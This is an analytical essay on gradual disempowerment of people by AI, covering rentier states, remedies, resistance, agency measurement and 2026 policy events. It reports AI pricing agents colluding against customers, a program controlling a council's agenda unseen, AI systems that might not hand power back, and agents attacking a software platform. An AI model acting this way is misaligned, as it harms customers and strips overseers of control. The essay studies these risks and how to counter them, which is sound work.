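Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a precedent for states funded mostly by AI. In October 2026 Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for taxes.

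Research on the "resource curse" supports this tendency, though researchers have long disputed its cause. The political scientist Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democracy. He considered several explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend freely, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. They can also pay for stronger security forces. And oil wealth may fail to bring the education and the industrial and service jobs that help people organise. The first two explanations readily apply to a government funded by taxes from AI. The third may also apply if AI takes those jobs.

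Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals. Comparing countries at one time can mislead, because a country may be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to its oil. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears from the 1970s onwards, when many governments took control of oil income that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

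If Andersen and Ross are right, who receives the money from AI matters a great deal. A state would resemble Saudi Arabia only if it owned or taxed the AI. Irwin and colleagues worry about the opposite case, where AI companies move their profits to low-tax countries and governments run short of money. Such a government would still need its citizens, but they would have less to give it, and it might have to do what the companies wanted.

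Several democracies have also lived with resource wealth. Norway had been a democracy for decades when prospectors found its large oilfields in 1969, and it remains one. Botswana has relied heavily on diamonds for most of its history since independence in 1966. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed throughout that time, and the party gave up power. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades from 1958, while oil supplied much of the government's income, before its democracy decayed. Income that doesn't come from citizens' work is evidently not enough to end democracy, and democracy seems more likely to survive in countries that had strong institutions before the money arrived.

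But none of these countries fully tests the argument, because oil revenue replaces taxes, not people. Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, drive and defend the country, and nearly all of them work outside the oil industry. Gulf monarchies also need soldiers and police, though many of their rulers have kept power for generations anyway. A state with automated workers, officials and soldiers would depend on its citizens less than any oil state has. The precedent is useful for judging the loss of tax revenue but offers little guidance on what happens when the state's other needs for its citizens disappear.

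Irwin and colleagues make the comparison sound worse than it is by writing that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have long provided citizens with public jobs and subsidies. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since a Saudi citizen can live comfortably and have almost no say in how the country is run.

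### Why one failure can spread

Economies, cultures and states often correct one another. Governments break up monopolies, newspapers expose corrupt ministers and customers leave companies that disgust them. People might hope to protect their position in one system by using the power they still have in the others.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that as people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, they will lose influence over the other two as well. A company that saves money by replacing people has a reason to lobby against laws that would protect their jobs, and it can use the savings to do so. It can also pay for films, news and friendly chatbots that make replacement look normal or kind. Once the laws are looser, it can replace more people and has more to spend. Meanwhile, the workers it has dismissed have less money for unions, newspapers and political parties.

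Links between systems can also spread improvements. If a government keeps its people well off, they can afford to support a free press, and the press can help keep the government honest. So the fifth claim alone doesn't establish that things will get worse. It does make the direction of the first large changes more important, because the links will tend to amplify them. It also weakens any plan that relies on one healthy system to repair the others, if AI is displacing people in all of them at about the same time.

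This is why a remedy can move a problem instead of solving it. Suppose the government in the tax illustration repays workers the 31.5 they have lost. They can buy food and rent homes as before, so they still influence what the economy produces. But their income now depends on a government that doesn't need their work and can reduce the payments, so redistribution protects them only while the government acts in their interests. Workers had some power over the state when it relied on taxing their earnings, and the payments don't restore that power.

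Alaska has a small version of this arrangement. It pays each resident a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil revenue. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the dividend by about half. Two years later, Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore it in full, but the legislature approved less than he had promised. The payment was an ordinary political decision, open to bargaining every year. For most Alaskans, it supplemented their wages.

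The "token tax" that Irwin and colleagues propose has the same limitation. It is a surcharge on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it billed. The tax would apply only to final customers, so a chatbot that one business supplied to another would be exempt. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, which would give some revenue to countries without AI companies of their own.

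Such a tax could prevent a budget crisis and give governments an income that grows as machines do more of the work. For a time, this income would still depend on ordinary people's spending, since they are the final customers, so governments would have a reason to keep them solvent. Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to this period. In a later stage, which they regard as an extreme forecast, AI would consume resources as well as produce them, and governments would lose this reason. Irwin and colleagues want legislatures to act early, while governments still have an incentive to look after citizens.

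Regulating culture would also shift the burden to the state, because a ministry with the power to remove harmful AI-generated ideas could also remove criticism of itself.

### What permanence would require

All of this could happen and still be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a lasting loss of meaningful human influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to restore it. Under this definition, people could be permanently disempowered even if they survived and lived comfortably. Delegation alone doesn't meet the definition, because people may keep the right to overrule the machines, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

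These safeguards might disappear gradually in a country that automates its power stations. The government could call the old engineers back in the first year, but forty years later they would be dead, the manual controls scrapped and the university courses closed. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly told CBS News that people lose skills they stop practising, and then nobody can repair a system that goes wrong. The country could still send students abroad if another country had kept its engineers, or train new engineers from books if its electricity supply continued in the meantime.

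For the loss to be permanent, several conditions would have to hold everywhere at about the same time. Votes and lawsuits would have to stop affecting what officials, or the machines that replaced them, did. Strikes and boycotts would have to stop hurting anyone. Rebellion would have to be hopeless, which probably requires automated police and soldiers. No large country could remain outside the process, since it might serve as a refuge or an example. The new order would also have to last, without a breakdown or a quarrel among its rulers that gave people another chance.

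In an interview with the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Umělá inteligence*), the AI expert Jan Romportl said that totalitarian regimes have suffered from an inability to innovate, and that AI could remove this weakness and stabilise such a regime permanently. This would remove one cause of collapse, but regimes also fall because they lose wars, because heirs fight over the succession, or because the army changes sides. Automated soldiers might prevent the last of these, but a quarrel between two heirs who each controlled some of the machines could be as dangerous as a mutiny.

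Kulveit and colleagues call the possible loss "effectively irreversible", but their six claims explain the decline much better than they explain why nobody could ever undo it. They argue that each step weakens people's ability to reverse the earlier ones, but they don't identify the point at which that ability would reach zero. The weakening does make early action valuable, though whether people would notice and act in time is a separate dispute.

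The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work Kulveit and colleagues discuss, describes a different way that AI could do permanent damage. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a very powerful AI causes in one sudden event, with her "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment needs no such shock. Institutions could become richer and more efficient throughout, while people mattered less to them. The warning signs would therefore differ. Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, disorder would mount and society would recover more slowly from each crisis. Under gradual disempowerment, a government might report record growth every year, and the trouble would show up only in figures on who was receiving the income and making the decisions.

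### Four kinds of remedy

The first kind of remedy that Kulveit and colleagues recommend is collecting such figures to measure how much influence people and AI systems have in each part of society. Researchers could track the share of income that goes to people, the share of what people read and watch that AI produced, and the share of legislation that AI drafts. Such measurements have begun, but a statistic showing that AI wrote a law may not show whose wishes the law reflects.

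The second kind would limit the influence of AI directly. Governments could require humans to make critical decisions or restrict the right of AI systems to own property. They could also tax AI revenue heavily and use the money to support human participation in important work. These measures address the cause of the problem, but they also reduce competitiveness the most. A country that adopts them alone may fall behind one that doesn't, so they probably need international agreement.

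The third would strengthen human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and requirements that people be able to understand what AI systems produce in fields such as law and science. They also suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests faithfully in negotiations too fast or complicated for them. A delegate might keep a landlord from using software to outmaneuver a tenant. But it would add to the work that AI does for people, and the tenant would still need some power over the landlord for her delegate to bargain with.

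The fourth remedy is research into aligning whole societies, whereas most existing work tries to align one AI system at a time. Its aim is to find out how people can keep their values and influence in an economy or state that no longer depends on their labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to require ideas from several fields, including economics and the study of complex systems. It is the only remedy that addresses the central difficulty, but it is the least developed, because nobody yet knows what a solution would look like.

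Mitchell proposes a more modest measure, which she calls strategic friction. Developers and employers would build in fixed points where a person has to take part in the work, to catch mistakes and maintain that person's skills. This would help preserve the ability to recover. But a firm that adds friction when its rivals don't faces the same pressure as the hammer maker, so the practice would probably need regulation to last.

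In October 2026 Kulveit told CBS News, "We can't be in the situation where we are competing with the machines", and said that people would probably lose. On this view, training workers to be more productive may delay their loss of influence, but that influence must eventually rest on something other than being useful. Retired people are a partial model, because in many democracies they have full votes and secure pensions without working or fighting for the state. But those countries still need the retirees' children as workers and soldiers, so the example is weak evidence of how a state would treat its citizens if it needed none of them.

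## Would people notice and resist?

Gradual disempowerment would take years, during which people could vote, strike, sue and riot. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, argues that the scenario is less plausible because it leaves out most of these responses. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, for including only positive feedback, in which a change has effects that push it further. In a model with only positive feedback, even a small early loss of influence tends to grow. Negative feedback works against a change, as when people who have lost their jobs to machines help elect a government that taxes the machines.

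Jedlička blames technological determinism for the omission. He prefers a metaphor from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People also decide whether to open the door, and those who want to go through can pay others to open it, as the American government did by funding the Manhattan Project.

The criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues recommend remedies, all of which require people to act in time. They also consider revolt, but Jedlička points out that they assume security forces equipped with AI would hold it off. That assumption is plausible late in the process, when machines do most of the policing, but much less so while governments still depend on human officers. Much therefore depends on whether people resist before they lose the means to.

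### What resistance can achieve

Jedlička argues that events could take a different course at many points, but some of those courses would give people no more influence than before. Resistance restores their influence only if institutions still need people or have to answer to them after the unrest ends.

Jedlička's historical examples are mixed. When the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect, but the Swing Riots may have had an important indirect one. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that areas exposed to the riots elected more supporters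 of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Reform Act followed in 1832, but it gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and hardly any of the rioters benefited.

A more encouraging example is the Writers Guild of America, which won rules on AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. The rules bar studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. Jedlička expects skilled professionals such as writers to organise better than earlier displaced workers did. But the strike worked because the studios still needed human writers. The case suggests that workers should bargain early, and that they need an agreement someone will still enforce after they lose their bargaining power.

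Jedlička also imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", including people whose jobs depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", drawn from people who had lost work or independence because of it. The conflict could lead to a settlement that protects those who lost out, or only to turmoil, and a government that feared sabotage might buy more automated police. Jedlička notes that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, or even permanently. Disorder may also help anyone who wants to seize power. In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a co-author wrote that gradual disempowerment mattered partly because it made a takeover more likely.

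How people interpret events affects whether they resist. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers may blame AI for redundancies that bad management caused, and Jedlička thinks their belief will matter more politically than the true cause. Such a mistake might make people act before the real damage is done, but a temporary rise in wages could also falsely reassure them.

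The "social singularity" in Jedlička's title is the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, use or regulation. This could happen before the technology arrives, so predicting a disaster might prevent it. But fear of falling behind is also such a reaction, and it could lead a government to build faster.

Early decisions can be very hard to reverse. Britain, for example, settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846. If a country decided now that a human judge must approve every prison sentence, it would keep training judges and running courts around that rule. But courts could also become locked into sentencing people without a judge's approval, if they install software that nobody later knows how to replace.

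Differences between countries are a better reason to doubt that people everywhere would lose influence at once. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections to help it absorb job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party to keep tight control over how AI spreads. That control would keep some humans in charge but would not give ordinary citizens any more say than they have now. Regions that adopt AI more slowly would also have to withstand economic and military competition from those that adopt it faster.

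His psychological mechanisms could also either reduce resistance or provoke it. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children became attached to warm, touchable robots within days and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away, although the robots couldn't speak. People who grow up with such machines may defend them. Others may feel that AI is limiting their freedom and fight to get it back, a response psychologists call reactance. But people can react this way only to restrictions they notice, and a job applicant may not know that a program left a vacancy off her list.

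Jedlička makes a smooth, unopposed decline look less likely. He doesn't show that resistance would usually succeed, and he says its outcome can't be known in advance. He also allows that the gradual scenario might unfold for a long time before a revolt interrupted it, and warns that societies' past success in correcting themselves doesn't guarantee they could do it again when the machines are cleverer than people.

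### Votes, property and enforcement

Another objection is that people don't need jobs to stay in control. They can elect governments that tax automated companies if they keep the vote, and dismiss the managers if they own the companies. British aristocrats lost most of their political power over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but many of their families stayed rich because the courts continued to protect their property.

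*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a post on LessWrong, offers an analogy that can help test this. Monkeys live in a large, valuable forest beside a city where humans make all the important decisions. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely speak for them. A good representative might secure a law against felling the trees. But the monkeys couldn't read the law, judge whether it was good, or punish anyone who broke it. Their safety would depend on humans enforcing it against other humans who wanted the timber.

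The post also discusses whether AI diplomats could end an arms race between small states. A state with a less sophisticated diplomat might reject a complicated power-sharing agreement, fearing that it would eventually lose its influence anyway. So even honest representatives might fail to reach a deal that would benefit everyone they represent.

The main reply to the objection is that a right is useful only if somebody has a reason to enforce it. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but too few people with power had any reason to act on the ruling. President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it, and in 1838 soldiers drove most of the Cherokee from their homes.

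Other groups have recovered rights that existed only on paper. Since 1870 the US constitution has forbidden states to deny anyone the vote because of race, yet by the early twentieth century southern states had stopped most of their Black citizens from voting. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave federal officials the power and duty to intervene. This supports Jedlička's view that organised people can reverse a long decline. But the civil rights movement had forms of pressure that automation might remove, such as the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, which hurt the bus company because most of its passengers were Black.

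Enforcement can also fail because looking away is easier than accusing someone. In a comment on the forum GreaterWrong, Tunçarslan writes that cameras stopped players from using AI to cheat at the board game Go. Fair-play committees had not stopped them, because accusations brought appeals and ill feeling. This is only a forum comment about a game, but tax inspectors and judges face similar choices. An official whose government depends on an AI company may find it easier not to pursue a complaint against that company.

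Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction when they write that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared. People could still vote, and officials could still count the votes, but the winners would have little power to change anything. The objection about votes and property is therefore strong as long as the people who run the courts, police and army have their own reasons to protect other citizens. Once machines did that work, a citizen's property would be only as safe as the machines' instructions, so it would matter most who could change them.

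### Shell games and flinches

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit (2025) describes how people answered his argument in conversation. When he said that automation might take away workers' economic power, they replied that the state would redistribute the money. When he said that states might stop responding to people they no longer needed, they pointed to democratic culture. When he said that culture might drift too, they suggested that economic policy or government could fix it. He compares this to a shell game, in which a trickster moves a pea between cups so that nobody can find it.

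Each reply is sensible by itself, but none helps much if all three systems come to depend less on people at the same time. The votes-and-property objection has this weakness if it relies on the state to protect owners and on owners to restrain the state. Its proponents have to identify at least one institution that would still serve people after it had stopped depending on them, and explain why.

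Kulveit also describes a "flinch", in which intelligent people follow his argument about the economy, then change the subject, for example to whether machines will ever replace masseurs. Others turn the argument into a story they already know, such as multipolar failure. A researcher who commented on the essay recognised the temptation to dismiss gradual disempowerment, not knowing what to do about it, and carry on with technical alignment, where the work was clearer.

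Alignment researchers often told Kulveit that future aligned AI would solve the problem, much as Shulman had argued that such AI would warn people in time. Kulveit replies that the most powerful systems will probably belong to a company or government, and that weaker AI will already have changed what these institutions want by then. An AI that served such an owner faithfully might not serve everyone else. He also thinks the AI companies have little reason to pursue the question. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses the future of biology in detail but offers little more than a call for a broad conversation about how to organise the economy once the present arrangement no longer makes sense.

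Kulveit's account is subjective, and he ends by admitting he doesn't know what is really going on. An argument isn't true just because people avoid it, and some of them may have changed the subject because they found it weak. In the comments on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reader objected that people do sometimes think about consequences and act against their immediate incentives.

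### Counting who decides

Whether people act in time depends partly on whether they can see what is happening. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, propose a way to measure this erosion. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

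The central idea is the decisive coalition. In social choice theory, a coalition within a group is decisive between two options if the group chooses whichever one all the coalition's members prefer, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

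They describe three ways AI reduces human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. In AI agenda control, AI systems influence which options people get to consider.

An invented town council shows how the measures work. It has seven members and decides by majority, so any four who agree can decide a vote, and there are 35 such groups of four. To save money, the town removes four councillors, and any two of the remaining three can then decide. Later, the town gives the empty seats to four AI systems.

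| Council | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Only humans | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 humans | 4 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 humans | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 humans and 4 AI systems | 4 | 35 | 0 | 1 |

The final council has as many minimal coalitions as the original, and they are the same size, but their members have changed. The four AI systems can decide everything if they agree, and the three humans can no longer decide anything by themselves. If all four AI systems are copies of one model and always vote alike, the humans' votes never affect the outcome.

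Agenda control is harder to detect. Suppose the town never admits the AI systems, and the three remaining councillors must choose a library, a swimming pool or a car park. Their preferences, from best to worst, are:

- Councillor A: library, pool, car park
- Councillor B: pool, car park, library
- Councillor C: car park, library, pool

The three voters prefer the library to the pool, the pool to the car park, and the car park to the library, each by two votes to one. A program sets the order of the votes, putting two options against each other and then the winner against the remaining option. If it starts with the pool and the car park, the pool wins and then loses to the library. Starting with the library and the car park makes the pool the final winner, and starting with the library and the pool makes it the car park. The program can therefore choose the result without having a vote, and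 the table would still show three humans in complete control.

The order of the votes matters here only because the councillors' preferences form a cycle. If they all wanted the library, no order would defeat it, but the program could still leave it off the list. So an auditor would have to examine the options that never reached the council as well as the votes.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could consist of AI systems, but it doesn't have to. A jury that must be unanimous, for example, has only one minimal decisive coalition, the whole jury. The end state is therefore alarming only if the coalition has the wrong members.

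To apply these measures to a real institution, someone must be able to say who belongs to the deciding group and what its decision rule is, which is easy for a council and hard for a stock market. The count also treats a person who thinks carefully and a person who signs whatever the software recommends as equally influential. It leaves out everyone outside the group, such as residents who oppose the car park and can protest at the town hall, so Jedlička's criticism applies to a count of coalitions as well.

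Military targeting shows how hard the classification can be. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, a program for handling battlefield information, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Many of the 2,000 probably processed information and made no decisions, so the change may have disenfranchised fewer people than it appears. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes a problem closer to agenda control, in which a human formally authorises the use of force after AI has shaped how they see the decision.

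In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A falling override rate could mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking it. Auditors could tell the difference by inserting some recommendations they know to be wrong, much as airports test baggage screeners by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images. Boudreaux and Moon are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

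Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover their agency. AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from thousands of decision processes would be costly and complicated. High cost alone wouldn't make recovery impossible, and the model can't establish how likely recovery is. Sienicki and Sienicki use separate numbers for how much influence people have at a given time and the probability that they will keep or regain it. The RAND measures are a way to estimate the first number, but estimating the second would require evidence about how people and institutions respond once they discover a loss of influence.

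### What people did in 2026

Many people in and around the AI industry noticed a danger in 2026 and tried to act, which provides some evidence on this question. In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that gained 1,171 signatures. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to set the pace.

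The letter didn't change any company's incentives, but it made it easier for signatories to see how many others were worried, which John Schulman gave as a reason for signing. The employees also have unusual power because their companies can't easily replace a thousand experts. They expect AI to learn to do their research, which would reduce that power.

On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", a call for the industry to coordinate and slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their response contradicts the view that executives are too busy competing to notice a danger. But a company sacrifices nothing by endorsing an industry-wide slowdown until it has to slow down itself.

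Anthropic later accepted some of that cost. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the main training of the company's next flagship model. He said no safety incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the model's abilities to safety and related tasks, and more than 100 others were to follow. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time.

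This was a real change in behaviour, but a competitor could still use the six weeks to catch up. Investors didn't visibly punish the delay. Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days before the announcement, and UA.News reports in a longer Chinese version of its article that they rose by 16 per cent on the day it was made. That day, a broker also recommended the shares and a major index added them, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti suggests that slowing down may suit the laboratories, because each more capable model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, a short delay is weak evidence that companies will give up profits for safety.

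Amodei's November essay also proposed federal laws to change companies' incentives. Companies would have to let inspectors work inside them and submit their models for testing, and a regulator could ban a dangerous release. For an initial 60 to 90 days or so, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones, except for some safety work. If enacted, a rule like this would resemble the inspector in the two-firm game, because a cautious company would no longer lose ground to a reckless one.

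In a response published the same day, OpenAI suggested an adjustable limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving to the next level. UA.News points out that OpenAI didn't specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so the proposal, too, was a statement of intent. OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether competitors could legally agree to slow down together. Jensen Huang opposed a slowdown, which would reduce the construction that his company, the chipmaker Nvidia, makes its money from.

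The US government preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September the White House announced an accord with six companies that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

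On 3 December officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and set deadlines for the commitments listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

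Deadlines make a broken promise easier to see, so the accord may put a company's reputation at slightly more risk than a general statement would. But a company could miss every deadline without breaking the law. The companies would also pay their own auditors, who would start up to a month before the minimum standards were due. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories themselves stressed the need to develop auditing standards.

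State laws have done more to change incentives, because breaking them can lead to fines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public, about 80,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The laws can make it cheaper to report an incident than to hide it, but they don't remove the commercial advantage of moving quickly.

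Companies can also try to weaken state laws through Congress. According to UA.News, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had promoted drew criticism after it leaked in October, and one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state ones. In his November essay, Amodei said that federal law should set a minimum and states should be free to go further. Public criticism made the company change its position, which is a modest example of the negative feedback that Jedlička describes.

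Most of this activity was about the visible danger that AI might escape human control, and reports that AI agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face increased the alarm. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear is less dramatic, and hardly any of the new rules address it. For example, a company could replace its whole accounts department with AI while meeting every deadline in the accord and obeying the laws of California and New York.

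## What has been observed in groups of AI agents and among their users?

If a company replaced its accounts department with AI agents, they would soon be dealing with the agents of its suppliers and customers. Researchers have begun to test the results of such dealings, mostly in simulated markets. Simulations leave out a great deal, but researchers can repeat them with different participants.

### Agents that set prices

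Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had AI agents run competing shops. The agents used a fairly small open model from DeepSeek. They were told to maximise profit and could communicate only through their prices. In each round, each agent set a price and then saw its own sales and profit. In most conditions, it also saw its rival's past prices. Each condition was run ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run.

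With two sellers, the competitive price, at which neither could earn more by changing only its own price, was about $1.47. A monopolist who owned both shops would have charged about $1.92. Two agents instructed to value future profits highly settled at $1.80 on average, 22 per cent above the competitive price, while two agents that counted only the current round's profit settled at $1.47.

The patient agents did what their owners wanted, and customers paid more. This supports the claim that AI systems can collectively cause harm even when each one serves its owner. But the owners made money, so the result has little bearing on Christiano and Critch's dispute about companies whose AI ends up harming their own shareholders.

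Keppo and colleagues explain the high prices by the threat of a price war, which works like the boards' threat in the two-firm game to drop their check-ins for good. That threat worked if a firm valued next year's result at least half as much as this year's. Their formula shows how much more patience a firm needs if its rival notices cheating only with probability ρ. With that game's scores (4 for cheating alone, 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does), the minimum becomes:

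(4 − 3) / [(4 − 3) + ρ(3 − 2)] = 1 / (1 + ρ)

When the rival notices only a quarter of the time, the firm has to value next year's result at 80 per cent of this year's. The simulated shops behaved roughly as this theory predicts. Prices were only 10 per cent above the competitive level when only one agent was patient, and 7 per cent above when one agent couldn't see the other's past prices.

Companies that are patient and can see what their competitors are doing can therefore sustain a safety agreement as well as a price-fixing one. A regulator who stops companies from seeing one another's data may keep prices down, but may also make it harder for them to check that others are keeping a promise to slow down.

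Adding sellers helped customers less than Keppo and colleagues suggest. They compare every price with a fixed competitive price of $1.47, but under their own demand formula the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Five sellers therefore overcharged by more than the 3 per cent this comparison shows.

| Sellers | Average final price | Competitive price for that number | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
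| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Prices among the five sellers never settled, so the figure for them is an average of the lowest price in the final round. That average is still well above the price under full competition.

Pairing different kinds of software had a larger effect. When one seller was a language model and the other was an older type of program that learns by trial and error, prices stayed 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one hardly helped, and prices were still 21 per cent above that level. Drexler hoped that variety among AI services would make collusion fragile, but a difference in size alone may not be enough. Keppo and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing software in real markets raised profit margins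 only where all the local competitors used it.

### Rules with and without enforcement

A written ban on collusion may achieve very little. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of firms, run by language models, that decide how much to make of several products. Such firms can avoid competing by dividing the market, with each specialising in different products. The experiment used six pairings of models and 90 runs in each of three conditions. In one condition the firms had no special rules, in another their instructions banned collusion, and the last added a public rulebook and a separate program that watched the market and imposed penalties.

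Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without rules (about 45) and in 5.6 per cent of the runs with enforcement (about 5). A ban without enforcement brought no reliable improvement.

A warning had some benefit in a smaller experiment with another DeepSeek model, reported in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026). The paper measures prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Agents instructed not to undermine profitability averaged 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24, and a penalty that grew with overcharging reduced it to 0.08. The agents were not told about the penalty and saw only that high prices had become less profitable. Adding a competitor that set its prices at random pushed prices below the competitive level. Each condition had seven runs, and Garra calls these effects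 exploratory.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. When the instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales, the average without any regulation was −0.17. A company could therefore raise or lower the risk of collusion by changing a sentence, perhaps without realising it.

Both experiments support the reasoning behind the inspector in the two-firm game by showing that enforcement can change what agents do. But the simulated regulators had an easy job. They could see every price or quantity, they knew what competition would look like, and no firm could lobby them or move to another country. The experiments therefore don't show whether real governments could provide that enforcement.

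Letting agents talk to one another can also harm outsiders. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers built on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet colluded more when they could exchange messages. Oversight reduced the collusion, but urgency could sustain it despite the oversight.

### Sharing a lake

Groups of agents sometimes do better when they make their own rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents fish from a simulated lake for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needed seven fish a round, and the fish left in the lake then doubled, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the group could take 50 fish a round indefinitely and needed only 35. The simulation extends GovSim, in which most groups failed to preserve their shared resource, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026).

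Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with 40 runs in each condition. In half of the conditions, agents could propose, discuss and vote on laws, and a computer applied the laws that passed. When fish were plentiful, 30 of 40 groups with laws lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 21 of 40 without laws. The difference is encouraging but could be due to chance, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

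Laws hardly helped when the lake's capacity fell to 56. It could then supply 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five. One group in 40 avoided starvation with laws, and none did without them. Agents often proposed expelling a member, which would have balanced supply and demand, but they passed only 1.6 per cent of the laws whose preview named who would be expelled. In a controlled test, the same expulsion law won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named someone who would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen in a later round.

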